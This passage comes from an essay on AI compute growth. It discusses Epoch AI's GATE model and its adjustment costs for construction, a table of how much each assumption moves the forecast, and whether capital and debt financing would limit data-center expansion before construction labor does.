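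An individual AI company can also grow by taking a larger share of the world's compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates OpenAI's compute at about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, roughly a ninth of the world total in January 2026. If the world's compute grew only 1.7 times a year, OpenAI's could in principle grow 2.5 times a year for more than five years before OpenAI had all of it. Two companies of that size could both grow at that rate for less than four years. The owners of the other chips would want a high price, but a construction slowdown might barely slow the leading companies' growth for some time.

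### How GATE treats building and physical work

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a much more complete model of AI and the economy. Investment buys chips and research, which raise effective compute. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of all tasks, which raises economic output, and part of that output pays for more compute. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to maximize people's long-run consumption.

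The share of tasks that AI can do rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, as in the illustration above. *GATE* has no separate category for physical tasks. It ranks tasks only by how much compute they need, so wiring a building can differ from writing a contract only in compute, and the model doesn't require robots for the wiring. Epoch AI acknowledges that the distinction between manual and cognitive work is probably important, but says that good data on robots and physical tasks doesn't exist.

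Slow construction enters through adjustment costs, which make compute more expensive the faster the economy adds it. If the economy adds capacity at a yearly rate x, measured as a fraction of the existing stock, the average price of each unit rises by a factor of

[(1 + ax)^χ − 1] / (χax)

Here a is a timescale, set to two years because fabs typically take about that long to build, and χ, which is 4 by default, sets how steeply the cost rises. With that default, adding 10 percent a year raises the price by about a third, adding 50 percent multiplies it by 3.75, and adding 100 percent multiplies it by 10.

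These defaults look too steep for the recent boom. They imply that if compute grows 2.5 times a year and another 30 percent of the chips wear out, compute would cost about 14 times the base price. Epoch AI takes that base price from small purchases of Nvidia's H100. But in Epoch AI's cost estimate for a large data center, everything besides the computing hardware adds only about half of the hardware's cost. Costs may rise more steeply once AI has taken most of the workers and suppliers it can attract from other industries.

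In Epoch AI's model, high adjustment costs discourage rapid investment but don't impose a delay. The model's planner can get compute immediately by paying enough, whereas a real developer can't buy a finished fab at any price if nobody has started building one. The adjustment costs also don't fall as AI automates construction, so robots never make it easier to build quickly in the model. Epoch AI leaves explicit limits on energy and chipmaking to future work, and its essay on lead times describes as dubious the model's result that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI now.

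Users of *GATE* can assume either that workers move freely to tasks AI can't do or that they never change tasks. Even in the second case, a shortage of electricians would limit output less than in the example above, because the default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6. With that elasticity, automating 90 percent of four fifths of the work and 20 percent of the rest would raise output about fivefold, rather than 1.25 times. This value may be reasonable for a whole economy, which can make more of some goods and fewer of others. But inside a data hall, extra concrete can't replace a missing cable, though over several years engineers could design halls that need fewer connections on site.

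The models described earlier leave out different parts of the problem. Binder's model of a fully automated economy includes construction delays but no extra cost for building faster. Bara's model does separate physical from mental tasks, but it takes the growth of compute as given.

### Which assumptions matter most

The table shows how the illustration's results change with its assumptions. The figures are multiples of the compute installed at the end of 2026. Each row after the second changes one of the second row's assumptions.

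| Assumption | End of 2031 | End of 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Power keeps doubling every year | 98 | 244 |
| Automation as in the illustration | 18 | 43 |
| Computation per watt rises 1.34 times a year | 27 | 97 |
| Workforce grows 10% a year | 23 | 76 |
| Nobody replaces old chips | 14 | 33 |
| Automation advances half as fast | 13 | 19 |
| Electrical work stays at 20% automated | 12 | 18 |
| No automation | 11 | 15 |

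Compute growth depends most on whether power can keep doubling. If developers can sustain that for a few more years by outbidding other industries, training workers and moving work into factories, they will gain far more compute than these robots would provide by 2031.

Chip design has the next largest effect. Using the 1.34 that Pilz and colleagues measured, instead of 1.25, adds more compute over five years than automation does. Automation has most of its effect in the sixth year, when little human work remains. At that point, the pace of automation and the least automated trade matter a great deal. Hiring and chip efficiency are therefore more important than robots in a forecast of the next two or three years, while a forecast for the 2030s depends heavily on how well robots can handle cables.

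### Whether money would run out first

The illustration leaves out cost. At Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt, doubling power capacity every year would cost $880 billion in 2027, $1.8 trillion in 2028 and $3.5 trillion in 2029, the last being about 3 percent of today's world output. Depreciation and electricity for the resulting 160 GW would be roughly $1.2 trillion a year, at the costs per gigawatt given earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of about $105 billion a year in August 2026. That revenue would have to double about every year to cover those costs, though some of the compute would serve other businesses, such as advertising.

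Some people in the industry already see money as the main limit. Reporting on a panel of executives from three companies that rent out computing power, The Information describes capital rather than compute as the primary bottleneck. These companies have to raise large sums before they earn anything, so they may reach the limit sooner than Google or Microsoft. But even the largest companies are running out of cash to reinvest. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, further growth would depend on borrowing, savings or new investors.

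Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of debt raised for Anthropic's expansion. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips, which Anthropic leases for five years. Broadcom, which profits from sales of these chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centers, and Google guarantees part of the rent.

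The interest rates suggest how much the guarantee is worth. Most of the protected debt pays 5.75 percent and the unprotected part pays 8.5 percent, although the unprotected lenders are also last in line for repayment. If all $34.5 billion had been borrowed at 8.5 percent, the extra interest would have been about $950 million a year, compared with about $6 billion of yearly depreciation on a gigawatt of chips. Losing the guarantee would have been expensive but probably wouldn't have stopped the deal, if investors had still been willing to lend that much.

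Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the binding constraint in the near term. The evidence comes from one company, whose revenue rose from about $9 billion to more than $47 billion a year in five months. The financing arrangement, in which Broadcom guarantees most of the debt, may not scale. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 GW this way by 2028. If debt and guarantees grew in proportion to capacity, that would take about $690 billion of debt, with Broadcom guaranteeing $600 billion of it. A guarantee that large would reassure lenders much less, because a collapse in AI spending would hurt Broadcom just when it had to pay.

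A slowdown in revenue could make money the tighter limit within a few years. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success by then. Compute would still grow, though. Epoch AI found that the cost of leading AI supercomputers doubled every 13 months while their performance doubled every nine, so each dollar bought about a third more performance every year. If that continued, even flat spending would buy more new compute each year than the year before.

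Whether construction labor or money limits compute growth first depends on how much building robots can do. If crews can add only 10 GW a year, spending doesn't have to grow, and extra money would mostly bid up wages and the price of finished sites. If robots remove that limit, raising enough money becomes harder. The 110 GW added in the last year of the illustration would cost $4.8 trillion at today's prices. Cheaper building labor would reduce that only modestly, because about two thirds of the cost is computing hardware.
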